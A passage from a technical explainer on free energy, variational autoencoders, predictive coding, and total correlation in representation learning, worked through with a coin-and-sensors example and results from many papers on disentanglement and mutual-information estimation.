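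A starting guess of exactly 50% for the error rate would never change. Under that model the sensors carry no information about the coin, so every belief stays at the prior, which gives the learner no reason to change its guess. Larger systems can fail in a similar way.

### Training a network to infer

Working out the best belief for every observation is easy for the coin but too slow in larger models. A common shortcut is to train a second network that computes a belief directly from an observation.

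The Helmholtz machine of 1995 has such a network. An overlapping group of researchers published the wake-sleep algorithm, a simple method for training it, in the same year. In the wake phase, the recognition network picks latent values for real data, and the generative network adjusts its weights to make the data more probable given those values. In the sleep phase, the generative network produces simulated data from latent values of its own, and the recognition network learns to recover those values from the data. In the coin example, the model would simulate a toss and three sensor readings. Heads would have produced 90% of the simulated readings of 1, 1, 0, so the recognition network would learn to give heads the correct probability of 90% for those readings.

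The sleep phase doesn't quite minimise F. It measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction, and it trains the recognition network on simulated data, which may look nothing like real data early in training. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, avoided both problems by training the two networks together on F itself. Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra developed much the same method independently. In a basic variational autoencoder, one training step goes as follows:

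1. The encoder reads an observation x and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent variable.
2. The program draws random noise ε from a standard bell curve and sets z = μ + σε.
3. The decoder turns z into a probability distribution over observations, which gives the reconstruction error, −log p(x | z).
4. The program adds the cost of leaving the prior, which for bell curves is ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).
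5. It works out how a small change to each weight in either network would change the total, and adjusts all the weights to reduce it.

The second step made the method practical by confining the randomness to ε. This makes z an ordinary function of μ and σ, so the program can differentiate it. Drawing z directly from the belief would hide how z depends on the encoder's weights.

The formula in step 4 gives the amount each latent variable adds to the free energy. A variable with μ = 0 and σ = 1 matches the prior, adds nothing and carries no information about x. One with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 adds 3.8 nats. Using a latent variable lowers the free energy only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than this amount, so the representation often omits minor details of the data. The means usually serve as the representation for later tasks.

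The belief is also limited to a separate bell curve for each latent variable. If the true posterior has two peaks, for example, F stays above the surprise however long training lasts. Training also adjusts the decoder, so it favours models whose posteriors the encoder can represent, and these may not be the models closest to the truth.

### Predictive coding

Predictive coding does without a separate encoder. The network's layers hold estimates of the latent variables, and each layer predicts the activity of the next. If we reduce the belief to a single best estimate and assume bell-shaped noise of fixed size, free energy becomes, apart from constants, half the sum of the squared prediction errors:

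F = ½ Σ ‖zᵢ − fᵢ(zᵢ₋₁)‖²

Here zᵢ is the activity of layer i, and fᵢ is the prediction that layer i receives from the previous layer. For each observation, the network first adjusts its activities until F stops falling, then adjusts its weights once to lower F further. Each layer's updates depend only on its own prediction error and the next layer's, so all the updates are local. This is one reason neuroscientists are interested in the method. Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, instead sends an error signal from the output back through every layer in sequence.

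In Rao and Ballard's 1999 model of the visual cortex, higher layers predict lower ones, down to the image. *Predictive Coding* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) points out that only the lowest layer's errors concern the observations, while the rest concern latent variables. *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding* (Seely and Gould, 2026) distinguishes this generative form from the discriminative form that Whittington and Bogacz introduced in 2017, in which predictions run from the input towards a label. Most recent work on larger networks uses the discriminative form, so it tests whether local updates can train a network but provides little evidence about the representations that minimising free energy would produce without labels.

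Predictive coding and backpropagation can increase the same weights by different relative amounts. Suppose an input of 1 passes through two weights of 0.5, so the hidden unit has an activity of 0.5 and the output is 0.25. The target is 1. Backpropagation increases both weights in proportion to 0.375. Predictive coding fixes the output at 1 and lets the hidden unit settle at 0.8. This leaves an error of 0.3 at the hidden unit and 0.6 at the output, so the first weight increases in proportion to 0.30 and the second in proportion to 0.48.

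Once this network settles, its energy is its ordinary squared-error loss divided by 1.25. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) shows that in linear networks with suitable scaling, this divisor approaches 1 as the layers get wider. The relative difference between the updates from predictive coding and backpropagation then shrinks in proportion to depth divided by width. In experiments with convolutional networks and small transformers, the two methods' updates also pointed in almost the same direction when the network was much wider than it was deep. However, each model was trained for only 100 training steps, partly because the deepest ones needed up to 100,000 steps to settle. The result also weakens one argument for predictive coding, because where the two methods agree, predictive coding can't learn anything that backpropagation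 wouldn't.

### Predictive coding in deep networks

Ordinary predictive coding gets worse as networks get deeper. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (Qi, Forasassi and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit at five to seven layers and attributes it to errors that differ exponentially in size between layers. *ePC* (Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to how computers simulate the settling process. Each update typically passes on only 1% to 10% of the error signal. After four to eight layers, the signal is too small to change an activity in 32-bit arithmetic, so the layers nearest the input may learn nothing.

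The proposed solution, ePC, adjusts the errors rather than the activities, which connects every layer directly to the output. On a 20-layer linear network, ePC reached the same settled state more than 100 times faster. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Network | Standard predictive coding | ePC | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 5 layers | 86.7% | 88.7% | 88.6% |
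| VGG, 7 layers | 77.8% | 89.0% | 88.9% |
| VGG, 9 layers | 76.4% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 53.7% | 92.2% | 92.4% |

(The 53.7% comes from an earlier benchmark, because standard predictive coding was unstable in the researchers' own runs.) The drawback is that ePC computes its settling updates with the same kind of global backward pass that backpropagation uses. It simulates predictive coding quickly, but without the local settling that made predictive coding attractive as a model of the brain.

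*μPC* (Innocenti, Achour and Buckley, 2025) keeps the updates local and rescales the signals in each layer according to the network's width and depth, so that they neither vanish nor explode. Networks with up to 128 layers trained this way reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about 89% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. No one had trained such deep networks with a local method before. But these tasks hardly need depth, since standard predictive coding reached 98.4% and 88.0% with four layers in tests by Goemaere and colleagues. *μPC* demonstrates stable training at this depth, but there is no sign yet that the extra layers help.

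Several successors use the same two data sets. *Error Highways* (Mohammadi and Ororbia, 2026) also trains 128-layer networks, by adding direct connections that carry the output error to selected hidden layers. Seely and Gould give each layer a running total of its past errors. In a linear network, these totals converge to exactly the signal that backpropagation sends. In their tests on nonlinear networks up to 128 layers deep, the method matched backpropagation, including on deep, narrow networks, where ordinary predictive coding does worst.

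In any local method where each layer communicates only with its neighbours, information about an error at the output needs at least as many rounds to reach the first layer as there are connections in between. *SpatialPC* (Prada, Matsumoto and Mali, 2026) shortens the route by folding the chain of computations onto a grid and adding short links between neighbouring points. In a layout with 65,536 units, the longest computation has 65,535 steps, but every unit is within 258 steps of the output. The paper proves that this distance can't grow more slowly than the square root of the number of units in a flat layout. The networks it trained had at most 256 units.

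The most convincing test so far uses ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in a thousand classes. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) trained a ten-layer network on the full-size images. The correct class was missing from its top five guesses 13.23% of the time, compared with 12.20% for the same network trained by backpropagation. During training, they nudged the network's output towards the right answer and away from it, then compared the two settled states. On a smaller version of ImageNet, nudging did much better than fixing the output at the right answer.

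Salvatori and Forasassi (2026), in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, get depth by joining a few layers into a loop, so that a network can do more computation by settling for longer. Their best version reached 93.5% on CIFAR-10, ahead of larger predictive coding networks. Another version, with only 105,000 parameters, solved 85.7% of hard Sudoku puzzles in one attempt, and 99.3% when it tried 1,024 relabelled copies of each puzzle and kept the most confident answer. They also used predictive coding to train a small transformer on 48 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Its perplexity was 111, which means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 111 equally likely tokens. The same network trained with exact gradients scored 113, so predictive coding did about as well, but both models are tiny by current standards.

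Speed remains a problem because, on ordinary graphics processors, predictive coding is about as fast as backpropagation only if the number of settling steps is close to the number of layers. Analogue hardware that settles physically might be much faster, but researchers have trained it only at very small scales, for example as networks of resistors. Kerjan and colleagues say it is unclear whether a predictive coding network could run efficiently on such hardware.

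### Free energy as a code length

Free energy is also the number of bits needed to send an observation using the latent variables as part of the message. Hinton and Zemel relied on this in 1994, using the "bits back" argument.

Suppose a sender wants to transmit the reading 1, 1, 0 to a receiver who has the same model. The sender picks a face of the coin, sends it using 1 bit, then sends the reading with a code designed for that face. The reading takes 3.63 bits if the face is heads and 6.80 if it is tails. If the sender always picks heads, the whole message takes 4.63 bits. If the sender picks heads 90% of the time and tails 10%, it takes 4.94 bits on average, which looks worse.

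However, the sender can make this random choice using part of another message that is waiting to be sent. After decoding the reading, the receiver can work out the same 90% belief and use it, together with the face the sender picked, to recover that part of the other message. The recovered part has an average length of 0.47 bits, the entropy of the belief. Subtracting it leaves a net length of 4.47 bits, exactly the surprise of the reading. With any other belief, the net length would be that belief's free energy, which is higher.

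This works well only on a long stream of data, because the sender has no earlier bits to use for the first message. In 2019 Townsend, Bird and Barber built a practical version, which compressed images of handwritten digits to almost exactly the size that a variational autoencoder's free energy predicted. A model with lower free energy is therefore a better compressor. But you can't tell from a message's total length how much of it describes the latent variables.

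### When the latent variables carry nothing

A variational autoencoder can achieve a low free energy with a useless representation. This happens most often when the decoder is powerful enough to model the data by itself, for example by predicting each pixel or word from the ones before it. The encoder can then output the prior for every observation, which is called posterior collapse. This reduces the second term of F to zero without worsening the reconstruction.

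We can reproduce it with the coin. The decoder could predict the first sensor as a fair toss, the second from the first, and the third from the other two. It can then match all eight probabilities exactly without a latent variable. The latent variable could instead be a full record of the readings, which leaves the decoder with nothing to predict. All three models in this table have the lowest possible free energy (figures are averages in nats).

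| Model | Reconstruction error | Cost of leaving the prior | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder predicts each sensor from earlier ones | 1.57 | 0 | 1.57 |
| Latent variable is the coin's face | 0.98 | 0.60 | 1.57 |
| Latent variable records all three readings | 0 | 1.57 | 1.57 |

Alemi and colleagues (2018), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, analysed this trade-off in general. They call the average reconstruction error the distortion, D, and the average cost of leaving the prior the rate, R. Free energy is D + R, and the information that the latent variables carry about the data lies between two limits:

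H(X) − D ≤ I(X; Z) ≤ R

The same sum can therefore occur with a high rate, a low rate or a representation that carries no information about the input. Alemi and colleagues confirmed this with autoencoders trained on handwritten digits. Among models with nearly equal ELBOs, some reproduced the original image closely, some produced the same digit in different handwriting, and others produced a digit unrelated to the input.

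Their remedy is to control the rate, either by aiming for a particular value or by minimising D + βR with a chosen weight β. A weight below 1 makes information in the latent variables cheaper. Another common approach is to start β near zero and raise it during training. This helps because the encoder's early output is mostly noise, and a decoder that learns to ignore it may never start using it again. The "free bits" method charges nothing for the first small amount of information in each group of latent variables, so there is no gain from removing it. Some designs use discrete codes whose cost is fixed in advance. (Some autoencoders instead put extra weight on the total correlation among the latent variables, in order to separate the factors behind the data.)

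Changing β alone would not recover the coin. Any β below 1 favours the full record of the readings, and any β above 1 favours the decoder that uses no latent variable. Aiming for a rate of 0.60 nats would require knowing the answer beforehand, and even then a powerful decoder could get the same free energy with a latent variable that carries 0.60 nats of information about the first sensor alone.

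Weakening the decoder works better. Suppose it has to predict each sensor from the latent variable alone, and that variable can take only two values. Free energy then reaches its minimum only when the variable matches the coin's face, though the labels for heads and tails may be swapped. Designers of image models similarly limit the decoder's pixel inputs to nearby pixels, so that the latent variables have to encode the picture's large-scale structure. In both cases, the designer's assumptions about the data determine which of the equally good compressors the system learns.

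## When are the two objectives the same?

The weakened decoder that recovers the coin also links free energy to CorEx. It predicts each sensor from the latent variable alone. Earlier versions of CorEx could handle only discrete or Gaussian variables, so Gao, Brekelmans and colleagues set out to train it with neural networks in *Auto-Encoding Total Correlation Explanation* (2018). They found that the quantity their networks had to maximise was a constant minus the free energy of a variational autoencoder (VAE).

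### From total correlation to free energy

The derivation starts from the CorEx objective, with the latent variables now called Z. Because the data fix TC(X), minimising TC(X | Z) + TC(Z) amounts to:

maximise TC(X; Z) − TC(Z)

An encoder q(z | x) computes Z from the data. If it computes each latent variable separately, the objective can be rearranged, as before, into two sums of mutual information:

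Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; Z) − Σⱼ I(Zⱼ; X)

The first sum measures how much the latent variables reveal about each data variable, and the second measures how much each latent variable records about the data as a whole. Both are hard to compute for something like photographs, so Gao and colleagues replaced each term with a bound:

I(Xᵢ; Z) ≥ H(Xᵢ) + average of log p(xᵢ | z)

I(Zⱼ; X) ≤ average of D( q(zⱼ | x) ‖ p(zⱼ) )

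In the first bound, p(xᵢ | z) is a decoder's prediction of one data variable. The two sides are equal if the prediction is exactly right, and any error lowers the right-hand side. In the second bound, p(zⱼ) is a prior chosen in advance. The two sides are equal if the encoder, averaged over all the data, produces each latent value with the probability the prior assigns to it.

Adding up the bounds gives familiar quantities. The decoder terms sum to minus the reconstruction error, and the divergences sum to the cost of leaving the prior. Together they are minus the free energy, so:

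TC(X) ≥ TC(X; Z) − TC(Z) ≥ Σ H(Xᵢ) − average F

The entropies H(Xᵢ) depend only on the data, so training can't change them. Lowering the free energy therefore raises a lower bound on the CorEx objective. Keeping track of what each inequality gives away turns the bound into an exact account:

average F = H(X) + TC(X | Z) + TC(Z) + decoder error + prior mismatch

None of the last four terms can be negative, so free energy reaches its minimum, H(X), only when the latent variables explain all the dependence in the data and are independent of one another, and the decoder and prior are accurate.

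### The conditions

The bound matches the standard VAE's objective under three conditions, all of which basic VAEs meet. The encoder must model the latent variables as independent given the data, the decoder must model the data variables as independent given the latent variables, and the prior must be a standard Gaussian.

Some of these conditions matter more than others. Gao and colleagues point out that the final bound also holds for encoders that don't factorise. Any prior with independent latent variables gives a valid bound, and the Gaussian is needed only to match the standard VAE. But the decoder has to factorise, because the CorEx objective has a separate term for the information about each data variable. The decoder can still be a large network that computes all the pixel probabilities together, as long as it then treats the pixels as independent.

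How restrictive this is depends on the data. *Discovering and decoding latent mean-field structure with variational autoencoders* shows that the latent variables must carry at least as much information as any two halves of the system share, because the decoder has no other way to make the halves correlated. A few latent variables were enough for three physical models in which every particle responds to a common field, and the remaining total correlation was indistinguishable from zero. Two latent variables also reproduced the joint firing of 40 cells in a salamander's retina, which earlier models had described with about 800 pairwise connections. But on the two-dimensional Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that interact only with their neighbours, a VAE with one latent variable matched the average magnetisation but missed the correlations between magnets.

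CorEx and the VAE arrive at the same loss from opposite directions. CorEx starts with the encoder and the true distribution of the data, which together determine the ideal decoder. The true distribution is unknown, so a second network approximates that decoder. A VAE starts with a prior and a decoder, which together determine the ideal encoder, the Bayesian posterior. Calculating the posterior exactly takes too much computation, so the second network approximates the encoder.

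The starting point affects which changes look natural. Someone who starts from a generative model may want to make the decoder more powerful, which risks posterior collapse, where the latent variables carry no information. CorEx scores such variables zero because they explain none of the dependence.

### Checking it on the coin

For the three sensors, the bound is 3 − 2.27 bits with the correct model and beliefs. This is 0.73 bits, exactly their total correlation. (The prior here is a fair coin and not a Gaussian, but the bound works in the same way.)

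Other choices of latent variable show where the free energy comes from. Each row of this table uses the best possible decoder and prior, and all figures are in bits.

| Latent variables | TC(X given Z) | TC(Z) | Average free energy | 3 − free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.73 | 0 | 3.00 | 0 |
| A copy of the first sensor | 0.09 | 0 | 2.36 | 0.64 |
| A majority vote | 0.04 | 0 | 2.31 | 0.69 |
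| A draw from the posterior over the coin's face | 0 | 0 | 2.27 | 0.73 |
| One variable that records all three readings | 0 | 0 | 2.27 | 0.73 |
| Three variables, each a copy of one sensor | 0 | 0.73 | 3.00 | 0 |

The last column reproduces the CorEx scores of the sensor copy and the majority vote. The latent variables in the last two rows contain the same information but get very different scores. Three separate copies move all the dependence from the sensors to the latent variables, where the TC(Z) term penalizes it. A single variable with eight values has no other latent variable to depend on, so it avoids the penalty and gets the same score as the coin unless the designer limits how many values it can take.

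Because its decoder reads all the latent variables together, the neural version can also represent the exclusive-or triple, which the original CorEx algorithm can't detect. Training might still fail to find the right latent variables.

The equivalence is algebraic, so it gives no independent support to either objective. If minimising free energy learns something useless from a data set, maximising the CorEx bound with the same networks will learn the same thing. A lower free energy doesn't guarantee a better CorEx score, since the decoder or prior may have improved while the encoder stayed the same. The shared bound also doesn't make either objective sufficient for intelligence. A learner that reaches the minimum free energy in the coin example models the three sensors perfectly, but the loss gives it no goal and no way to choose actions.

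### Stacked layers and AnchorVAE

The neural version can stack layers as the original CorEx did. Adding the objectives of two layers gives:

TC(X) − TC(X | Z¹) − TC(Z¹ | Z²) − TC(Z²)

The second layer replaces the penalty TC(Z¹) with the dependence it leaves unexplained, plus any dependence among its own variables. Gao and colleagues show that the corresponding bound has the same form as the objective of a hierarchical VAE, which stacks layers of Gaussian latent variables. Whenever a layer's own objective is positive, its variables have a lower total correlation than those of the layer below.

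They tried this on the MNIST handwritten digits, with 64 continuous variables in the first layer and a single ten-valued variable on top. Without using labels in training, the top variable sorted the digits with 85% accuracy. Of the two first-layer variables that carried the most information, one controlled a digit's rotation and the other its width. But they had chosen ten values to match the ten digits, and a single variable has no total correlation, so the experiment is a weak test of whether the variables in higher layers become more independent.

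AnchorVAE is a second method from the CorEx view. The objective contains a separate term, I(Zⱼ; X), for each latent variable, so a designer can encourage a chosen few to carry more information by reducing their penalty for departing from the prior. Gao and colleagues trained an AnchorVAE with 2,048 latent variables on CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and halved the penalty for the first five variables. Those five carried the most information about the image, about 3.5 each. Changing them one at a time altered skin colour, head direction, the smile, the amount of hair and the lighting. In an ordinary VAE with the same network, the most informative variable (3.1) mixed skin colour with hair, and the next (2.8) mixed expression with head direction. The evidence that AnchorVAE separates these factors more cleanly is a visual inspection of a few images, without a score or repeated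 runs.

The prior mismatch term also suggested a change to how samples are generated. In an ordinary VAE trained on CelebA with 128 latent variables, about 20% of the variables had a variance above 2, although the prior assumes a variance of 1. Sampling each variable separately from the values the encoder produced gave more realistic and more varied faces than sampling from the prior, and it requires no retraining.

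### Total correlation inside the VAE's penalty

Total correlation also appears when we decompose the VAE's KL term, which measures how far the encoder's output for each data point diverges from the prior. *ELBO surgery* (Hoffman and Johnson, 2016) splits the average of this term into the information that the latent variables carry about the data and the divergence from the prior of the encoder's output averaged over the data. For a VAE with 20 latent variables trained on MNIST, the KL term averaged 20.2 nats, with 10.7 from information and 9.5 from divergence. The information could be at most 11.0 nats, enough to identify each of the 60,000 training images, so the encoder was giving almost every image its own code.

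Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, divided the divergence further, using the fact that the prior treats the latent variables as independent:

average cost of leaving the prior = I(X; Z) + TC(Z) + Σⱼ D( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) )

The last term is the prior mismatch from before, which compares each latent variable with its own prior. When the decoder factorises, the reconstruction error splits in a similar way:

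average reconstruction error = H(X | Z) + TC(X | Z) + decoder error

Free energy therefore contains two total correlations, one among the inputs and one among the latent variables. CorEx *maximises* the total correlation it explains among the inputs, while several kinds of VAE *penalise* total correlation among the latent variables, so the two aims don't conflict. The data fix TC(X), at 0.73 bits for the sensors, and a good latent variable leaves little of it unexplained. The encoder creates TC(Z) and can remove it. The CorEx objective includes lowering both TC(X | Z), the dependence left unexplained, and TC(Z).

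Masked diffusion models, a recent kind of language model, also predict variables that depend on one another. They save time by filling in several missing words at once, but they choose each word separately. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* shows that the resulting error is the total correlation among those words, given the visible text, plus the errors in predicting each word by itself. *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* (Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues, 2026) notes that the probabilities of the individual words can limit this total correlation but can't determine it. Likewise, each sensor would show heads half the time whether the sensors' total correlation were 0 or 2 bits.

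### FactorVAE and β-TCVAE

Before 2018, a common way to encourage separate factors was the β-VAE, which multiplies the whole cost of leaving the prior by a number β greater than 1. This puts pressure on TC(Z), but it also charges more for information about the data, so reconstructions become worse. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE add extra weight only to the total correlation:

minimise F + γ TC(Z)

FactorVAE uses this form. β-TCVAE multiplies the total correlation inside F by β, which is equivalent to setting γ = β − 1. In CorEx terms, both methods give more weight to making the latent variables independent than to explaining the data. They differ in how they estimate TC(Z). Estimating it is difficult because the distribution of the latent variables depends on every image in the data set.

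Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, trained an extra network for FactorVAE. They took the latent values for a batch of images and shuffled each variable separately across the batch, which destroys the dependence between variables. The extra network, called a discriminator, learns to tell real combinations from shuffled ones. If D is the probability it gives to a combination being real, then:

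TC(Z) ≈ average over real combinations of log [D / (1 − D)]

Suppose three latent variables copy the coin's three sensors. Real combinations are unanimous 73% of the time and shuffled ones 25% of the time, so a perfect discriminator would give a unanimous combination a 74% chance of being real and a mixed one 26%. The formula gives a total correlation of 0.73 bits. In practice, the discriminator consistently underestimated the total correlation, but the true value still fell during training.

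β-TCVAE needs no extra network. For each latent value z, it estimates how common z is by adding up the probabilities that the encoder assigns to z for the images in the current batch. The batch always includes the image that produced z, which would make z look too common, so the method divides the sum by the batch size times the size of the whole data set. The estimate is biased, but it is cheap and adds no settings to tune.

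Kim and Mnih tested FactorVAE on 737,280 simple images that varied in shape, size, rotation and position. To score it, they held one factor fixed, varied the others, and checked whether the latent variable that changed least identified the fixed factor. FactorVAE averaged about 0.82 out of 1 at its best setting, compared with 0.73 for β-VAE at the same reconstruction error. Neither method reliably captured shape. On images of 3D scenes, the two methods' best average scores were similar, and FactorVAE's reconstruction error was only about 1.5% lower (3,515 against 3,570).

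Such comparisons need to control for reconstruction error, because an encoder that ignored its input and always output the prior would have a total correlation of zero. Kim and Mnih call low total correlation "necessary but not sufficient" for separating the factors.

Chen and colleagues scored models by how much more information the best latent variable has about each factor than the second best. β-TCVAE generally had the highest median score on the simple shapes and on computer-generated faces. Across 40 random starts per setting, the settings with lower average total correlation also had clearly better average scores. On pictures of chairs, β-TCVAE found the four properties that β-VAE was known to find, plus the chair's material and the rotation of a swivel chair's legs. However, half of its runs could still do poorly, and it succeeded less often when the true factors depended on each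 other. Chen and colleagues also found that FactorVAE did worse than β-VAE when built from fully connected layers, so FactorVAE's advantage depends partly on the network.

Both methods remain in use. *Agentic Exploration of PDE Spaces using Latent Foundation Models for Parameterized Simulations* applies β-TCVAE to simulated fluid flows. But newer methods mostly separate factors better. In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025), FactorVAE beat the paper's own method on pictures of cars, by 0.906 to 0.877 on Kim and Mnih's score. But on MPI3D, which shows a robot arm moving objects, FactorVAE scored 0.152 and β-TCVAE 0.179, while the new method scored 0.708. Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, tested whether retraining from a different random start finds the same factors. On CelebA, tuned variants of β-VAE reproduced at most 16 features,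 compared with up to 150 for a method that requires each latent variable to change the image in a direction perpendicular to the others.

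## Does a good score guarantee a useful representation?

Kim and Mnih could compare FactorVAE with competing methods because they knew the true factors behind every image. A learner with only raw data can judge its latent variables only by its objective, and very different sets of latent variables can reach the same score. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that even unlimited data would not identify the true set.

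### Many sets of independent factors fit the same data

Suppose each image shows an object whose position and brightness are independent Gaussian variables with a variance of 1. If we plot position against brightness, the points form a round cloud, which looks the same after we turn the axes by 45 degrees. The turned axes give two new variables, (position + brightness)/√2 and (position − brightness)/√2, which are also independent Gaussians with a variance of 1. A decoder that converts them back to position and brightness before drawing the image will produce the same images with the same probabilities. But changing either new variable alone changes both the position and the brightness.

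The proof extends this to any set of independent continuous latent variables:

1. Replace each variable by its percentile, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the matching value on a standard bell curve.
3. Rotate the resulting round cloud so that every new variable mixes all the old ones.
4. Undo step 2, then step 1.

The rotated variables have exactly the same distribution as the original ones, and infinitely many rotations are possible. A representation that separates the original variables mixes the rotated ones, and the data give no reason to prefer either set.

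A similar problem arises with two independent coins that have three sensors each. We can describe the six readings using the two faces, A and B, or using A and a variable M that records whether the coins match. A and M are also independent, and together they determine B. With either pair, the average free energy is 4.54 bits, and both TC(X | Z) and TC(Z) are zero, so neither objective distinguishes the real coins from the alternative. The original CorEx algorithm would still select A and B, because it relates each sensor to one factor at a time, and a single sensor on the second coin shares no information with M. Its assumption that sensors form separate groups is an inductive bias, meaning that it favours some solutions over others, and it happens to be correct in this example.

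The theorem therefore rules out a method that works on every data set, but a method could still succeed on a particular one. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) likewise argues that real data may have structure that leads some models to the true factors.

### Twelve thousand models

To find out whether existing methods have suitable biases, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They trained six kinds of VAE, including FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, on seven image datasets. For each method, they tried six strengths of its extra penalty, with 50 random starts at each strength. They used the same network design for all the models and six measures of how well each model separated the factors.

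On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random start. Because of the random start, a run with a bad setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

This matters more because reconstruction error, free energy and the total correlation of the latent variables did not reliably identify the good runs without labels. The researchers also chose the best setting on one data set and reused it elsewhere. They checked how often the result at least matched that of a randomly chosen model, which would happen about half the time by chance.

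| Where they reused the setting | At least as good as a random model |
|---|---|
| Same data, same measure, new random start | 80.7% |
| Same data, different measure | 62.6% |
| Different data, same measure | 59.3% |
| Different data, different measure | 54.9% |

As the penalty got stronger, the total correlation of the *sampled* latent values generally fell, as intended. But people usually use the encoder's *means* as the representation, and for most methods the total correlation of the means rose. This can happen because sampling adds noise, which can hide dependence. If two means are perfectly correlated, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the encoder adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each, the samples have a correlation of only about 0.01.

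Separating the factors better also did not reliably reduce the number of labels a later task needed. This evidence is weaker because few of the models separated the factors well. The images were also simple, and the researchers fixed the range of penalties in advance, so some methods might have done better with other penalties. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) is a longer follow-up that reaches the same conclusions and adds that the measures differ systematically in what they count as separated.

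### What can break the tie

The theorem assumes that the learner gets separate samples in no particular order, all from one distribution. Most replies to it drop that assumption.

Suppose the images are frames of a video. Position changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 from one frame to the next, and brightness changes faster, with a correlation of 0.5. The two 45-degree mixtures are still independent within a frame, but each has a correlation of 0.2 with the other's value in the next frame. A learner that also requires its two variables to be independent of each other across frames can therefore reject the mixtures. It can't reject them this way if position and brightness change at the same rate, because the correlation between one mixture and the other's next value is then zero.

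Data from several environments can work in a similar way. If the variance of brightness is four times as large in a second environment, the same mixtures have a correlation of −0.6 there, while position and brightness remain independent. Weak supervision is another option. For example, someone might supply pairs of images with the same brightness, without giving its value. Both mixtures would usually differ within a pair, but the true brightness variable would not.

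*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) lists other kinds of structure that researchers have used, including interventions on the latent variables and the assumption that each latent variable affects few others. All of them require researchers to know something about how the data arose or to collect the data differently, because the objective alone can't supply this information.

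### Mutual information and invertible encoders

The same difficulty affects methods that maximise mutual information. In the late 2010s, several methods based on InfoMax learned very good image features by maximising an estimate of the information shared between two views of an image, such as two patches. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this information explained the good features by using encoders that can't lose information.

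In one experiment, researchers split images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves and gave each half its own encoder. Both encoders were invertible, so the original pixels could be recovered from their outputs. The mutual information between the two outputs was therefore the same as between the two halves, whatever the encoders' weights. If only mutual information mattered, training could not have improved the representations.

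The *estimate* of mutual information rose during training, and the features became more useful. The researchers measured usefulness by training a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted features, to recognise digits from the features of the top half of each image. Its accuracy rose from about 85%, which is what it gets from raw pixels. They then trained an encoder of the same design to make the classifier's task as hard as possible. This encoder also preserved all the information, but the classifier did worse with its features than with raw pixels.

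For example, a compressed image file contains everything in the picture, but a linear classifier would probably do badly on its raw bits. For the coin, we could number the eight combinations of sensor readings from 1 to 8 in any order and keep all 2.27 bits. A single cut-off gives the majority vote if the combinations with mostly heads are numbered 5 to 8, but not if they get the even numbers.

Tschannen and colleagues found two more reasons to doubt that information was responsible. Estimating mutual information requires a *critic*, a function that learns to tell matching pairs of views from mismatched ones. A more flexible critic gives a tighter estimate but led to worse features than a simple one. They also trained a convolutional network, which is designed for images, and a plain network until their estimates were equal. The convolutional network produced clearly better features, although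 the two did equally well (about 94%) when trained with labels.

Their preferred explanation is that these methods learn a useful notion of distance. Training with a simple critic pulls the features of matching views together and pushes those of mismatched views apart, which arranges the features in a way that suits a linear classifier. The experiments used only small images of handwritten digits, so they don't show how much each ingredient matters in a large system. But the argument from invertible encoders holds for any data.

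It applies only partly to CorEx and free energy. Any invertible recoding of the latent variables leaves TC(X | Z) unchanged, because the recoded variables contain the same information. TC(Z) can change, which rules out some recodings, but not the rotations in the proof by Locatello and colleagues, because those keep the latent variables independent.

### How much dependence a sample can certify

A high score may also be unreliable because nobody can measure it accurately. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a limit on how much mutual information anyone can certify from a sample.

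Suppose we know p exactly, have N samples from q, and want a lower bound on the KL divergence D(p‖q) that almost never exceeds the true value, whatever the distributions are. Now suppose another distribution, q′, draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. Since q′ gives each outcome at least 1/N of the probability that p does, D(p‖q′) is at most ln N. But there is at least a one in four chance that all N samples from q′ come from q, and then we can't distinguish them from samples of q itself. The bound must almost never exceed ln N on samples from q′, so it can't reliably exceed ln N on samples from q either.

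With a million samples, ln N is about 14 nats, or 20 bits. Certifying 100 bits would take about 10³⁰ samples. The theorem's limit for mutual information estimated from paired samples is looser, at 2 ln N + 5, or about 33 nats for a million pairs. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in an earlier proof that one popular neural estimator needed far fewer samples.

Total correlation is itself a KL divergence, and for two variables it equals mutual information, so the limit applies directly. With more variables, it is a sum of mutual informations:

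TC(X₁, …, Xₙ) = I(X₂; X₁) + I(X₃; X₁, X₂) + … + I(Xₙ; X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁)

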